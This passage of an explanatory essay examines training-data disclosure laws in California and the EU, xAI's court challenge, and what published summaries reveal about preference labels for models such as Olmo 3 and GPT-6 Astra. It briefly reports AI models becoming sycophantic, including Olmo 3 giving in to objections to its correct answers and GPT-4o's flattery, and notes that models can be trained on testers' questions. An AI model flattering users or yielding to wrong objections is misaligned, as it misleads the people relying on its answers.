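xAI, which develops Grok, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, forces it to speak in violation of the First, and is too vague. Details of its datasets are "highly valuable — and kept secret", the company told the court, as reported in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and only people with an approved need know where it stores the data.

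xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcement, but found the trade-secret claim too abstract, PPC Land reports. xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret.

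The ruling left open whether the law is constitutional. Bernal wrote that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That was not enough to block the law, because courts usually require a strong likelihood of success, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, explains in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

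xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. Outside groups filed briefs on its side, including the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about how these systems work. The court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

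The strength of xAI's argument, when applied to preference labels, depends on how much detail is disclosed. A list of labelling vendors, with the number of labels from each, could save a rival some expensive trial and error, but a statement that a company uses human preference data would not. Anthropic has already made such a statement. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

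If xAI won, outsiders would lose very little information about human labels, because the current filings contain so little. The ruling would have a larger effect on future laws. CAIDP warns that a broad constitutional ruling could discourage other states from requiring disclosure. A law that required counts of preference labels or copies of labelling guidelines would also be more vulnerable to xAI's argument than AB 2013 is.

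### Whether researchers need everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) argues for publishing the whole training process, using Goodfire's work on Olmo 3 as its example. When a model starts to misbehave, someone has to find out what changed, which examples caused it, and whether a correction would undo other improvements. Even a detailed summary of the preference data would probably have left out the fan fiction about dying fish, because nobody knew it was there.

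But Dolci is an unusually easy preference dataset to publish. Its labels came from models and fixed rules, so the Institute had no annotators to protect. The Institute also says it is not trying to make a profit, so it loses less if someone copies its recipe. A company whose labels come from contractors reading customers' conversations would have to give up far more.

Supporters of openness could answer that not every developer has to publish everything. Goodfire calls fully open systems "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species. Researchers can develop a method on Olmo 3, and a company can then apply it to its own private labels. This works well for methods, but it doesn't give the public facts about other models. For example, a finding about AI feedback in Olmo 3 can't show what OpenAI's contractors taught GPT-6 Astra.

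### Whether a summary is enough

The European Commission defends summaries as a compromise, meant to give people what they need to exercise their legal rights without requiring providers to reveal the exact mix of their data or how they select it. A summary is also short enough for people without technical training to read. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an essay supporting the California law, that the public needs to understand the "ingredients" of these models.

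A summary can be true and still omit the change that matters. Suppose both laws had applied in April 2025, when OpenAI added the user ratings that it later partly blamed for GPT-4o's flattery. On the EU form, OpenAI could have ticked "yes" for user data both before and after the update. California's law would probably have required OpenAI to post new documentation, because it covers updates that materially change how a system performs. But a sentence about using information from users would have been accurate in both the old and new documentation.

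This is partly a fault in what the companies wrote, and a better summary could avoid it. Here is an invented entry that would fit in the EU template:

> We used 1.2 million preference labels. Paid annotators in 12 countries supplied 40%, user ratings 25%, and our own models 35%. We collected the labels between January 2025 and May 2026 and used them to train two reward models. User ratings supplied about a tenth of the total reward. We discarded 15% of the annotators' labels, mostly because annotators disagreed.

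This disclosure paragraph would not give rivals data to train a model on, and it reveals no one's conversations. If the next version showed user ratings making up two-fifths of the reward, a reader would know to test for flattery. The Commission can revise the template, so it could require these figures. But readers still could not verify the figures or use them to find a small cluster of harmful preference pairs.

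### Testing the finished model instead

Some people would rather regulate what AI systems do than what went into them. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company wanted lawmakers to focus on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes. One could make a similar case for keeping preference labels private, since users encounter the model's behaviour and outsiders could test that instead.

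Olmo 3 supports this argument. Reading its preference pairs would not have revealed that it would become more sycophantic, but researchers found the increase by objecting to its correct answers. Anyone with access to a model can run that test, even if its developer has published nothing about its training.

Testers check only for behaviours they have thought of, and OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not include one for sycophancy. Developers can also train a model on the kinds of question that testers ask. CAIDP argues that leaving some dangerous material out of the training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model to make weapons, and that outsiders need information about the data to tell whether a developer has done this.

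Testers can reply that they can keep adding tests, whereas a developer's account of its data may never improve. For someone deciding whether to use a model, even extensive documentation could hardly replace a good test.

Tests of a model reveal little about whose preferences it learned, because the same behaviour could come from annotators' labels, users' ratings or another model's answers.

### Reasons, and the chance to dispute them

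Orr, writing in October 2026, thinks the debate about contents misses the more important point, which is that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why someone put it there or how anyone could object. People improvise many decisions as they build a dataset, but the documentation later presents these as a tidy sequence, so readers can't see that the developer could have decided differently. Orr compares current filings to "transparency theater", legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase for compliance that is mostly performance.

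NVIDIA told annotators to choose the shorter answer when they saw no difference, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first during training. People could reasonably dispute either instruction, but only if they knew about it. Neither law requires a developer to publish or explain such instructions.

However, a company can write a persuasive explanation after the fact, and outsiders can't check it without some of the labels. A company also can't give reasons for effects that nobody chose. The Allen Institute gave a reason for preferring a large model's answers to a small one's, and that reason had nothing to do with making Olmo 3 give in to objections.

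Records made at the time would partly solve the first problem, because a dated log of changes to the guidelines, with the reason for each, is harder to tidy up later than a summary written for a regulator. The second problem remains, so reasons can supplement data and tests but not replace them.

The chance to object also requires someone who has to respond. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. These could help someone report a missing or misleading summary. Someone who simply disagreed with a labelling rule would have no obvious ground for complaint, since the AI Act's summary requirement doesn't cover whether the developer's preferences were good.

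### What an outsider can check about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated September 2, 2026, the day before the model went on the market. The table applies the questions a reader needs to answer before drawing conclusions from preference labels.

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did people supply preference labels? | OpenAI and its vendors "create data" | Whether this included any comparisons of answers |
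| How many labels were there? | More than 10 trillion tokens of text in total | Any figure for human-made data |
| Who were the annotators? | "Experienced professionals" in one example | Their number, countries and fields |
| What were their instructions? | Nothing | All of it |
| Did users contribute? | Yes, through products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Whether OpenAI used their conversations, their ratings or both |
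| Did models supply feedback? | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models generated data | Whether any of them judged answers |
| When did OpenAI collect the data? | Some of it as late as August 6, 2026 | Dates for any labels |

OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the AI model, but "yes" when asked whether it used data from its other services or products, and then named ChatGPT. Perhaps it took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public had not yet used. Someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used people's chats.

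A critic might claim that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on ChatGPT conversations. The summary supports this, although OpenAI writes only that it "may use" interactions, subject to users' privacy settings. The critic might also claim that the model picked up habits from earlier GPT models. The summary makes this plausible, because OpenAI used those models to generate training data, but only a comparison of the models' behaviour could show whether the habits carried over.

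The summary is much less useful for checking claims about preferences. Readers could not use it to check whether annotators rewarded caution, whether most of them lived in one country, or whether users' ratings influenced this model more than the previous one. It would be equally consistent with a model trained on ten million human comparisons and one trained on none.

The summary may also become less informative over time. OpenAI wrote that its disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". When further training requires an update to a summary, the Commission expects providers to make it at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is significant. But if OpenAI collected a million new preference labels for a later release, every answer in the table could stay the same.

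The public has learned more about OpenAI's human labels from 404 Media's report on leaked documents than from either of the company's filings. But even the report and the summary together don't show whether the contractors' ratings helped train GPT-6 Astra.
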